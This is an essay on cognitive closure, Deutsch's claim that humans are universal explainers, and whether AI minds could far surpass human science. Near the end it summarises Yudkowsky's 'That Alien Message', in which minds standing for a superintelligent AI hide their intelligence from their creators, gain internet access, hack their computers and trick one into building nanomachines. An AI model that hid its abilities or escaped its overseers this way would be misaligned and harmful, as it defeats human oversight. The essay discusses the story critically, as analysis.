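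He claims only that this makes human closure a hypothesis to take seriously. His reply in the journal *Acta Analytica*, *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, argues against both Kriegel's objection to the animal comparison and his separate argument that people are not closed to the solution of the mind–body problem. The two partly agree, though, because Kriegel accepts that we can't expect an evolved mind to be immune to every kind of principled ignorance.

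The defence keeps the possibility open. However, the clearest gaps unrelated to language are in perception, and scientists have got around many of those with instruments.

Thomas Nagel's thought experiment in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) avoids the objection because his imaginary people can talk. Nagel observes that an adult with a permanent mental age of nine cannot learn general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He then imagines a world where everyone is like this and nobody more capable has ever existed. These people would have a language and know a good deal about their surroundings. One of them might wonder whether there were truths that none of them could ever understand. Such truths would exist even if the others told him the idea made no sense.

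People may be similarly limited compared with some other possible mind. Nagel's example shows that a species could ask questions, even this one, and still be unable to grasp some truths. It can't show that humans are such a species. The physicist David Deutsch argues that they aren't, because he thinks human minds can already understand anything that can be explained.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

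Most people who believe in closure don't claim to know what people are closed to. McGinn does. Unlike du Bois-Reymond, McGinn thinks that consciousness has a perfectly ordinary explanation, but that people can't reach it. His argument goes in steps:

1. Brain states cause conscious experience, and this is not a miracle. So the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that accounts for it.
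2. There are only two ways to find P, by examining consciousness through introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Analysing the concept of pain doesn't help either, just as nobody could have found out how life arose from matter by reflecting on the concept of life.
4. Studying the brain won't reveal P, because everything people perceive there is a physical thing in space, and so is everything they can infer from it.
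5. So people are closed to P.

The fourth step is the weakest. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, explains that McGinn relies on a "homogeneity" principle that people can form new theoretical concepts only by analogy with the large physical objects they perceive. P is not a spatial property, so no such analogy would lead to it. Pérez objects that physicists and chemists did not get concepts such as energy, spin and valence from spatial analogies. She also asks why psychology should be a special case. McGinn thinks people are born with an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology, and he accepts that they replaced the first with something much better. He would need to explain why they can't do the same with the second.

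In 1993 McGinn conjectured that people understand things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, as in geometry or grammar, and that consciousness is not built from parts of the brain in this way. Vlerick replies that statistical sciences such as epidemiology and economics don't seem to follow this pattern, so it doesn't describe everything human minds can do.

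McGinn has a separate argument about bats, which *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences* sets out premise by premise. To understand a theory, a person has to grasp all the concepts in it. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation includes the concept of that experience. People can't grasp that concept without knowing what the experience is like, and they can't know that without having it, so they could not understand the theory. Even if the argument is right, it concerns only what certain experiences are like, and doesn't imply a gap in physics or the rest of biology. A superintelligence that had never had a bat's experiences would face the same difficulty.

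McGinn also allows that the problem of consciousness may be *absolutely* closed, meaning that no possible mind, human or otherwise, could solve it. He says this would not surprise him.

More recently, McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, has suggested that people can't even properly ask how the mind depends on the brain. A small child who asks why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday has noticed something real but has asked about it in a way that nobody can answer. McGinn suspects that the question about mind and brain is like this. The word "depend" comes from talk about things like buildings and the weather, and people may have no concept for the real relation between mind and brain. This is another reason not to put much weight on Dennett and Kriegel's point that people can pose the question.

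### Having a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. People are *representationally* closed to something if they can't produce a correct theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed if they could produce the theory but never grasp it intuitively. McGinn needs representational closure, because he claims that the true theory of consciousness is inaccessible. But much of his evidence concerns how baffling the subject is. He calls the link between brain and mind eerie, and describes how the head spins when one tries to think about it.

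Separating the two gives four possible situations:

| Can people produce the true theory? | Can they grasp a theory of the subject? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Earth's motion around the Sun |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| No | Yes, but only a false one | Existing theories of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No, even if someone handed them the true one | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

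Quantum mechanics, the test case for this argument, allows a particle to be in a superposition of two locations, which seems to mean that it is in both at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, yet physicists wrote down the equations and use them to predict what particles do. Being baffled therefore does not mean that the true theory is out of reach. People can also understand a false theory very well, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, so a sense of understanding is not evidence of truth.

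As a clearer example, Boudry and colleagues point out that nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can still work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces.

The charge is right about McGinn's appeals to bewilderment. It seems less fair to his argument about P, which concerns whether people could form the concept and therefore does aim at representational closure. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the principle of homogeneity. Quantum mechanics is also an imperfect test. It shows that people can predict what they can't picture, but whether they have also explained it depends on how one interprets the theory. Similarly, a formula that perfectly matched brain states to experiences might leave McGinn asking why they go together.

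Chomsky's favourite example of a mystery, gravity, raises the same issue. Newton's law described gravity very accurately, but Newton thought it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space. Chomsky concludes that some features of the material world are real even though we cannot conceive of them. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn likewise holds that understanding a theory is not the same as understanding what the theory is about.

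If this is all they mean by a mystery, their critics can agree with them. But Newton's bafflement did not stop him from finding the law, so such mysteries do not prevent discovery. Intuitions can also improve. Boudry and colleagues quote Robert McCauley, who observed that people once found it just as strange that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill.

### Whether tools can remove the limit

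The case for closure usually concerns what a single brain can do unaided. McGinn compares mental skills to physical ones, noting that people walk easily, swim with effort and shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Likewise, the limits of an unaided brain don't determine what science can achieve with tools.

McGinn could answer that some problems need a new way of thinking, which extra power would not provide. But Vlerick argues that tools change how people think as well as how much they can handle. Kant argued that the human mind can conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that conception with another.

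Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and would therefore never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since.

The aliens would have been wrong to ignore how tools combine. Writing makes long calculations possible, calculation helps people design computers, and computers run models that nobody could work through by hand. Scientists also pool their understanding. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Even metaphors build on one another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it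 to the solar system, which had once been just as hard to understand.

Nobody can list what the combinations will do, because we don't know what tools people will invent. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery has to show that no possible combination would help. Showing this for consciousness would take more knowledge of it than McGinn thinks people can have.

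They also doubt that a limit would feel like hitting a wall. They expect something more like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but progress never becomes impossible. From outside, this would look like rising research effort with falling returns. In that case, there may be no truth that people absolutely cannot reach, but there could be many that they won't reach in any realistic amount of time. A more capable mind could get much further with the same effort, so the difference between a wall and a swamp may matter less in practice than in philosophy.

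The story of the anthropologists is weak because it concerns a limit that people did overcome, and truths that remain closed to them would never appear in such a story. An endless supply of new combinations also need not include everything, just as the even numbers go on forever without including an odd one. Boudry and colleagues concede that people may never represent some parts of reality.

Wolpert thinks tools may have this shortcoming. He agrees that tools and culture have reinforced each other and expanded human abilities exponentially, but he is not sure that they have added any ability of a wholly new kind. Evolution can only modify what a species already has, and culture may face the same restriction. If so, the apparent chasm between the savanna and modern physics may be only a "small divot" compared with what lies beyond human reach.

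### Mathematics made of finite strings

He suspects this mainly because all human mathematics has the same form. Every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. Every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Physicists write their theories in mathematics, so physics has this form too.

Human language also consists of finite strings. Chomsky and Dennett marvel that it lets people produce an unlimited number of sentences, but Wolpert is struck by how restricted it is. Language developed for purposes such as boasting around a campfire after a hunt, and he thinks we would be very lucky if it could also express every law of nature. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might likewise believe that its language could express every law. Wolpert finds it at least as plausible that people have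 described only the sliver of reality that fits their language and can't conceive of the rest.

He has similar doubts about category theory, which represents nearly every field of mathematics in terms of objects and the arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this simplicity beautiful, but it might reflect the simple minds of the people who made mathematics rather than mathematics itself.

Wolpert wonders what a less restricted mathematics would be like. Its proofs might be infinitely long, or their steps might form a continuous curve instead of a list. Logicians study infinitely long sentences, but their papers are still written in finite strings of symbols. Wolpert says that such work can only refer to these structures, which people cannot directly conceive.

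Finite strings can describe infinite things, so they are less confining than the comparison with ants suggests. The digits of pi never end, but a short program can generate as many as anyone wants. Finite strings can't describe everything, though, because there are more real numbers than finite strings, and so in any given notation most real numbers have no description of their own. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature involve anything that finite strings can't capture. If they do, today's computers would share the limitation, since they also manipulate finite strings, and an AI system running on them would not obviously be better off than people.

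Wolpert admits that his argument may undercut itself. If finite strings of English sentences can miss much of reality, then his essay, which is one such string, might miss whatever refutes it. He also worries about structuring the whole essay as a list of questions, because people may overrate the importance of questions just as a paramecium would presumably overrate the importance of sensing chemicals.

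Wolpert replies that the mere possibility of being wrong in some inconceivable way is no reason to give up an argument. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minuscule chance that a lion will appear beside you on the sofa, but this doesn't stop physicists from sitting on sofas. His answer is reasonable, but an optimist can equally say that the mere possibility that parts of nature are inconceivable is no reason to doubt that science can describe nature.

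### What remains of the argument

Some truths may be closed to human minds, even with every tool people could build. The "probably" in the original conclusion is harder to defend, because nobody can count the truths that people could never conceive, and the one detailed example, consciousness, depends on a doubtful theory of how people form concepts.

A truth that human minds cannot grasp could still affect what people observe. Wolpert suggests that some of what seems random, such as the outcomes of quantum measurements, or arbitrary, such as the constants of nature, might make sense to a mind with abilities that people lack. If so, a science that had reached the limit of its makers' minds could look finished to them. It would have good theories with some chance events and unexplained numbers, and nobody would suspect there was more to explain.

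Wolpert sees several ways people might find out whether some truths are closed to them, including contact with aliens or learning to communicate with whales. He expects more from minds that people create, by editing human genes or building AI systems, and thinks such minds will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years. People could ask these minds whether such truths exist, and could understand a "yes" without understanding the truths themselves. If the new minds could reliably predict events that human science treats as random, people would not have to take the answer on trust.

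## The argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that can be explained. He was answering the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

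Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind that understands something people can't must have either more speed and memory or an ability of a different kind.
2. If it only has more speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
3. If it has an ability of a different kind, then part of the world has no explanation that people could ever understand.
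4. Believing in such a part of the world is no better than believing in the supernatural.
5. So people can understand anything that can be explained.

On this view, no alien or machine could have a deeper kind of understanding than ours. An AI system that could create explanations would be a person, with the same range of understanding as any other person. Deutsch thinks each solution brings new problems, so he does not claim that people will ever know everything.

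### What a universal computer can do

The second premise relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. One table might make the machine add numbers, and another might make it sort names. He proved that a single machine can do the work of all the others. It reads a coded copy of another machine's table from its tape and carries out each step that machine would take. A phone can likewise play chess and then do accounts without new hardware.

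A universal machine needs only a few simple abilities, and people have all of them. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Deutsch points out that people can imitate the machine by mental arithmetic. Given enough time and paper, a person could run any program that a computer can.

Turing's proof is about abstract machines. Applying it to minds also requires that a universal computer can imitate every physical process, including whatever happens in a brain. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Deutsch says he has proved this, assuming quantum theory is true. He says in an earlier interview with Naval that aliens might have faster computers with more memory. If his proof is right, those computers still could not compute anything that ours can't, and no physical mind could work through Wolpert's infinitely long proofs.

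The argument so far concerns what people and machines can compute, and no theorem connects that to Deutsch's conclusion about what people can understand. He accepts that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thought, without a theory of what it is. He also says that nobody has such a theory, so his claim that people are universal explainers is a conjecture.

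### An hour for a machine and 110 billion years for a person

A machine that does 10¹⁵ steps a second can do a calculation of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps in an hour. A person doing one step a second, without sleeping, would need about 110 billion years, roughly eight times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they could finish in about 14 years, but extra people don't help if each step depends on the one before.

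Deutsch does not deny that such differences matter in practice. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), that nobody could solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. He answers that a person who needs a machine's speed can use the machine.

The person then has the result within an hour, but hasn't followed the calculation. Reading a record of the calculation at one step a second would take another 110 billion years. To understand why the result is right, the person needs an explanation much shorter than the record.

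Sometimes a person can take a shortcut to the answer a machine reaches by long computation. If a machine spent an hour adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 3.6 × 10¹⁸, a schoolchild could find the total in a few minutes by multiplying the last number by the next one and halving the result. The child could also understand that this works because the first and last numbers add up to the same total as the second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. Such shortcuts are probably the best reason to think that speed matters less for understanding than for computing.

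But some results may have no explanation short enough to study in a human lifetime. If the shortest explanation of a theory took 500 years to study, no person could understand it, while a mind a thousand times faster could study it in six months. In the theory of computation, this is only a difference in speed, but for someone with forty years to spend on research, it has the same effect as a difference in kind.

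### Following rules without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. By matching the shapes of the characters to the rules, he produces perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle wanted to show that running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything. The story also raises a problem for Deutsch's argument. If a person ran an alien's mind by hand, as a very long program on paper, the notebooks might contain the alien's insight into some theory while the person had no idea what the theory was about.

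Rees makes a similar point in Prospect. He accepts that a computer could in principle work through any process, but he doesn't think this alone amounts to "insightful comprehension". The summary of an Oxford talk he gave refers to concepts that human brains may be unable to grasp "even computer-aided", so he evidently doesn't think computers remove the limits on human understanding.

Deutsch's reply to Patel would cover this case. Suppose the alien's insight depends on a special part of its brain that people lack. That part must be a kind of computer, and it affects the rest of the brain by sending signals and changing chemical concentrations. An artificial device could compute the same signals and make the same changes, so a person fitted with one would have the insight too. This person would differ from the man in the room because the device would be part of the mind that understands.

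If Deutsch is right about the physics, this is persuasive, but it changes the claim, because Rees was talking about human brains without new parts. The same reasoning applies to chimpanzees. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks making them would be highly immoral. In that sense, quantum theory isn't beyond chimpanzees either, yet no chimpanzee will learn it by studying. If people are in a better position than chimpanzees, it must be because they can reach new ideas by thinking and learning, without changes to their neurons like the ones Deutsch describes.

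### Whether the ability to explain is all or nothing

Deutsch thinks people are in that better position because the ability to create explanations arrived all at once, in what he calls a jump to universality. He compares it to the history of numbers. Writing a million in ordinary Roman numerals takes a thousand Ms. A modest change to the system, using ten digits and letting a digit's place determine its value, removed that limit and lets anyone write any whole number compactly.

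Deutsch also argues that explanations let people reach ideas that evolution cannot. Evolution has to improve an organism in small steps, each of which the organism must survive. He told Naval that it could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because a strike every few million years exerts no steady pressure on survival. An engineer can propose a new tailplane in one sentence and reject it without crashing an aeroplane. For Deutsch, being universal means that "We can get to any idea" and then criticise it.

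This is a good answer to Wolpert's suggestion that culture, like evolution, can only modify what it already has. But it doesn't follow that people can reach *every* idea. In the comparison with numbers, ten digits can express any whole number, but no finite string of them exactly equals pi. A system is universal only over some range of things. Turing's theorem specifies exactly what a universal computer can compute, but nobody has specified the range of possible explanations, so nobody can check whether human thought covers them all.

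Patel questioned whether this ability is all-or-nothing, using the example of a cat. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump on the handle, which looks like a theory followed by an experiment. If the cat's creativity is limited, people's might be too. Deutsch replied that the cat isn't being creative, and that its genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with new surroundings. Such programs have odd gaps, he said. A dog caught in a bush will shake itself, but can't make things temporarily worse to get out. People can tell a story around a campfire about a wolf that nearly ate them, which Deutsch considers the same kind of activity as explaining.

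He may be right about cats, but his reply doesn't rule out minds that can explain some things and not others, and human minds could be among them.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Horgan raises the familiar objection that people did not evolve to understand black holes. Deutsch described to Sana his theory of why evolution would produce a general ability to understand things anyway. He thinks creativity evolved to help people learn each other's culture. An ape can copy a simple action but fails when the action has a complex purpose. A human child has to guess what the other person is trying to do, and people could later use the same guessing ability to improve their campfires and eventually to do physics.

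Deutsch calls this theory heterodox. It would explain why humans can think about so many different things, but an ability that evolved for guessing what other people mean could still be poor at finding ideas unlike any that people have had.

### Differences among people

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is puzzling that so few people understand quantum computing. Patel cited a national survey in which between 21% and 24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that in so large a group, the cause can't be their brains' hardware. He attributed it to software, meaning the ideas, interests and culture people have picked up. He gave the example of Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain prevents him.

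Patel answered with studies of identical twins who grew up in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, which he said is roughly as close as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unnoticed trait that leads adults to treat them alike at a particular age.

This is possible, but it is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard. According to the summary of his book in *Book Review*, a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. An unknown trait that acts at an unknown age could account for almost any result.

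Deutsch could have accepted the twin studies. A slow computer with little memory is still universal, so people could be born with different mental speeds and memory capacities and all still be universal explainers. The studies are a bigger problem for Hall, who, according to *Episode 53*, a podcast on universality and IQ, thinks universality gives everyone an equal capacity to learn.

But if Deutsch defends universality in this way, his claim is much weaker. A person may be able to understand quantum computing in principle but still fail to after a lifetime of trying. Physicists could be in the same position with a superintelligence's theories.

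### Whether the alternative is belief in the supernatural

The fourth premise depends on what Deutsch thinks is wrong with myths. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld. Anyone could substitute a different god with a different reason for going away, and the story would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis accounts for winter better because its details are hard to change without spoiling the explanation. It also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer during the northern winter, which is true.

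Deutsch thinks the claim "this is beyond human understanding" has the same fault as the myth, because people can say it about anything. When Patel asked about arguments that the problem of consciousness can't be solved, Deutsch compared them to the theory that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. No experiment except talking to him could refute this theory, but that is no reason to believe it.

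Deutsch does accept limits that come with an explanation. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no procedure can answer certain kinds of question. Even a limit like this might not prevent understanding. If a law of physics included a function that no computer could evaluate, he says, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the law.

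This argument is strong against anyone who declares a particular problem insoluble without saying why. It is much weaker against Rees, who only says that some truths *may* be beyond us. A theory that people can't understand could still be a good explanation for some other mind, just as quantum theory isn't supernatural because chimpanzees can't understand it. If the claim that human understanding has limits needs an explanation, so does Deutsch's claim that it has none. He would have to explain how human minds create explanations, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

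Horgan thinks physicists are already reaching their limits in quantum mechanics, Deutsch's own subject. In his view, they accept the theory because it works, even though most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. In Scientific American, Horgan says very few other physicists find this compelling and asks whether it is really an explanation if Deutsch is almost alone in accepting it. But physicists who argue against many worlds usually understand it and doubt that it is true, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the subject is beyond human minds.

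### What Deutsch says about AI

Deutsch thinks today's AI is useful but not a step towards a mind. He told Sana that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let him write perhaps twice as fast, and that AI used sanely will greatly speed up progress, as printing and the internet did. But he said these models are developing in "almost the opposite" direction to the one that leads to AGI. He said this in 2025, before AI systems made many of their discoveries in mathematics.

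Deutsch thinks a real AGI would be a person, so creating one would bring the same kind of benefit as having another person around. The world already has billions of people, and most of their creativity goes to waste. When the interviewer asked Deutsch about a billion minds as good as his own, he thought two might be an advantage. Exact copies would all want the same job, and he thinks people are valuable because they are different.

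Deutsch doesn't think speed would set an AGI apart either. He says a fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and a human can have a fast computer too. But an AGI would also do its thinking on the computer. Suppose a mathematician spends half her time thinking and half calculating. A computer that made her calculations instant would only double her output, because her thinking would take as long as before. A machine a thousand times faster could multiply an AGI's output by a thousand. She could match that only by speeding up her own thinking. Deutsch expects people to be able to do this with the same technology, but nobody can do it yet.

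In September 2025, Deutsch agreed to a test for AGI. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* describes an event in Berlin where the publisher Mathias Döpfner asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about his favourite book. Altman chose Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Döpfner surprised him by connecting Deutsch live from Oxford. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced that a future model, GPT-8, was AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model would also have to explain how it had found the theory and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

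The right equations alone would not be enough to pass the test. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that we know people are general intelligences by "telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. The test therefore works only if people can follow the machine's story. A machine whose theory was correct but whose reasons made no sense to anyone would fail, even if it was a mind beyond ours. Deutsch doesn't believe such a mind is possible, but this test couldn't show that he was wrong.

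### What universality would leave open

If Deutsch is right, humans could eventually understand any truth that has an explanation. McGinn would then be wrong about consciousness, which he thinks has an ordinary explanation that people can't understand. People could also, in principle, learn whatever a superintelligence could explain.

Universality doesn't determine how long any of this would take, or who would get there first. Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons do "not guarantee that we will get anywhere", and that decline could start tomorrow. He blames the recent slowdown in research on the culture of academic life, which he thinks people can fix. He believes that without a similar rigidity in theoretical physics from the 1920s onwards, physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and engineers would have built them in the 1960s.

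Quantum theory and Turing's universal machine both existed by 1936, but Deutsch did not publish his description of a universal quantum computer until 1985. If he is right that physicists could have had the idea in the 1930s, they went without it for about half a century despite being capable of it. A mind that thought a thousand times faster could do fifty years of thinking in less than three weeks. Human scientists could stay far behind such a mind indefinitely, even if they could understand everything it discovered.

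## What a more capable mind could find in the same evidence

If physicists could have thought of quantum computers fifty years earlier, they had not worked out everything that followed from what they already knew. A more capable mind might therefore make discoveries without new instruments. How many it could make depends on how far a mind can surpass ours and how far reasoning can replace observation.

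### Why human ability is probably not the ceiling

The argument that other minds could be much better at science than people runs roughly as follows:

1. How well a mind does research depends partly on its size, speed, memory and organisation.
2. Human brains have to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and use slow neurons, and they can keep only a few items in mind at once.
3. These restrictions come from biology, and physics allows much larger and faster systems.
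4. Small differences in ability among people go with large differences in what they discover.
5. So a mind without these restrictions could probably discover a lot that people miss, even in the same evidence.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed the main physical differences between brains and computers in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). A brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons and couldn't have many more without a larger skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 75 metres a second, while signals in a computer can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a chip takes billions of steps in the same time. When a person recognises a face in half a second, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps, one after another.

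The figures make it hard to believe that the brain is near a physical limit. They don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster, because billions of neurons work at once and a single step in a chip accomplishes very little. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. It would be quite a coincidence if the first species on Earth to do physics were also the best possible at it.

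For the fourth premise, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that such people's brains differ only slightly. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so a complicated new mechanism can't evolve unless its parts are already common. If a mechanism had ten parts and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Einstein's brain therefore presumably had the same machinery as everyone else's, with slightly different settings.

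The fourth premise is probably true but easy to exaggerate. Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so someone who is slightly quicker can look far more productive. Turing's 1936 paper answered a question that the logician Alonzo Church had answered by another method a few months earlier.

Gains could also shrink as minds improve, which Chalmers considers perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose people build a mind 10% more capable than themselves, that mind builds one 5% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Ability would keep rising but never get more than about 21% above the human level. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow, because small differences in ability among human designers seem to make a large difference to what they design. Nobody has a good enough measure of intelligence to settle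 this.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that machines would not rapidly improve themselves far beyond people. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats guessing on average across all possible problems. This use of the theorem annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial because it concerns problems chosen at random.

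Yudkowsky shows why that matters with a series of coin flips. Suppose heads, tails, tails repeats ten times. Laplace's law of succession, which estimates the chance of the next result from the earlier ones, uses only the totals. After 10 heads and 20 tails, it gives the next flip an 11/32 chance of being heads, or about 34%. A person sees the pattern and is almost certain that the next flip will be heads. Applying Laplace's law to more flips would never reveal it. The person would have no advantage if every possible series were equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns. Similarly, a mind that could recognise more kinds of pattern than people can might find laws in data that people have studied for years.

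Chollet also observes that people with exceptional IQs don't achieve proportionately more. He thinks the human environment, including culture and tools, holds people back more than their brains do. Yudkowsky replies that the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets either, and nobody concludes from this that people can't. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. No person could reinvent the game's strategy alone and then beat the champions.

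The chimpanzee comparison is a good reply because it shows that the range of ability within one species is a poor guide to what another mind can do. Go is a less useful comparison because its rules are complete and known, so a program can produce all the evidence it needs by playing. Biologists don't have a complete set of rules for a living cell. Chollet is also right that surroundings matter. If Newton had lived ten thousand years ago, he would have had no tables of planetary positions to explain.

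In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to ranking minds at all. He thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) develops a related view, that AI systems combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes in the same field.

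This is a fair description of AI systems so far, but it doesn't weaken the argument much. Chalmers shows that the argument can be restated in terms of a specific ability, such as programming, instead of "intelligence". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the point with an analogy to size. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is certainly larger than both. To go beyond people in science, a machine would only have to beat them at the abilities that research in some field requires.

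Kelly also notes that nothing else in physics is infinite, and asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum. It could be, but the existence of a limit isn't evidence that we are near it. The AI Futures Project observes that the fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, which is far below the physical limit, the speed of light.

### Whether judgment has much room above us

The economist Noah Smith makes a narrower case in Asia Times, where he suggests that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things: finding patterns in sparse data, turning them into judgment and putting them into words. His example is Terence Tao, perhaps the best living mathematician, who would seem superhuman in a conversation about mathematics but like any fairly smart person in one about where to have lunch. Smith expects AI to surpass Tao at mathematics but perhaps never to be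 much better than a thoughtful person at recommending films.

In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He grants that machines will have better speed and memory but thinks people can mostly get these from tools.

Smith's explanation is that data contain only so much information. Someone who recommends a film knows little about the other person's mood, and extra intelligence doesn't supply the missing facts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly think that chance sets a minimum error in predicting elections, and that trained people are already close to it. The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a minimum but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Around 1980, professional pundits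 would have looked like the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified ordinary people who did better, and teams of forecasters with good software later did better still.

Elections may well be close to the limit, and the AI Futures Project concedes that this is a well-chosen example. Judgment in research seems different, because the success of a line of research often depends on facts already in print, scattered over more papers than anyone can read, whereas whether a film will please someone this evening depends on a mood nobody has recorded. Smith's other evidence is that chatbots got much better at mathematics without seeming much more intelligent in conversation. But people may not be able to notice improvements above their own level, just as a beginner at chess can't easily tell a strong player from a champion.

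Smith's most important suggestion for science is that people are nearly as good as any mind could be at finding patterns in sparse data. Yudkowsky believes almost exactly the opposite, and wrote a story to explain why.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars all over the sky begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes are timed so that their light reaches Earth in a regular sequence. Almost everyone clever enough to help starts studying the pattern.

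They soon notice that each group of 32 signals resembles the one before it, and that the sequence approximately starts again at the 16,385th signal. This suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The stars stop after six weeks and 4,194,304 signals, so the grid has 256 rows.

After years of work, the scientists have two main theories. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The other is that it represents a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. To guard against theories that only fit data already seen, the scientists show bright students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' ideas predict the other 224.

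Ten years later, the stars flicker again. The first 128 signals show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, and the other theory fails. Physicists work out equations for the motion. After another decade, a third grid forces a major correction, but by the fifth grid the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

People are watching a video, one frame every ten years, from beings who run our universe as a simulation. Over thousands of years, the beings wave their tentacles to try to teach people the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are slow and rather stupid, and decide to hide their own intelligence. When the beings finally explain how to reply, people talk them into providing a connection to their internet. People then read the beings' physics papers, break into their computers and trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials that arrive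 in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that people control. All this takes people half a billion years from the beings' first attempt to speak to them, but only three days pass for the beings.

The people in the story stand for a superintelligent AI, and the beings stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein did not come close to using his observations efficiently.

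The story works better as an illustration of speed and numbers. Its people live through half a billion years in three of the beings' days, so they think about 60 billion times faster, and they have an unlimited supply of Einsteins. They still need more data at several points. The whole world thinks for ten years without being able to decide between two theories, then does so using a little over two minutes of new signals. Later, people learn from papers describing experiments the beings had already done. The story is also fiction, so the five-dimensional theory succeeds because Yudkowsky wrote it that way.

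### Three frames of a falling apple

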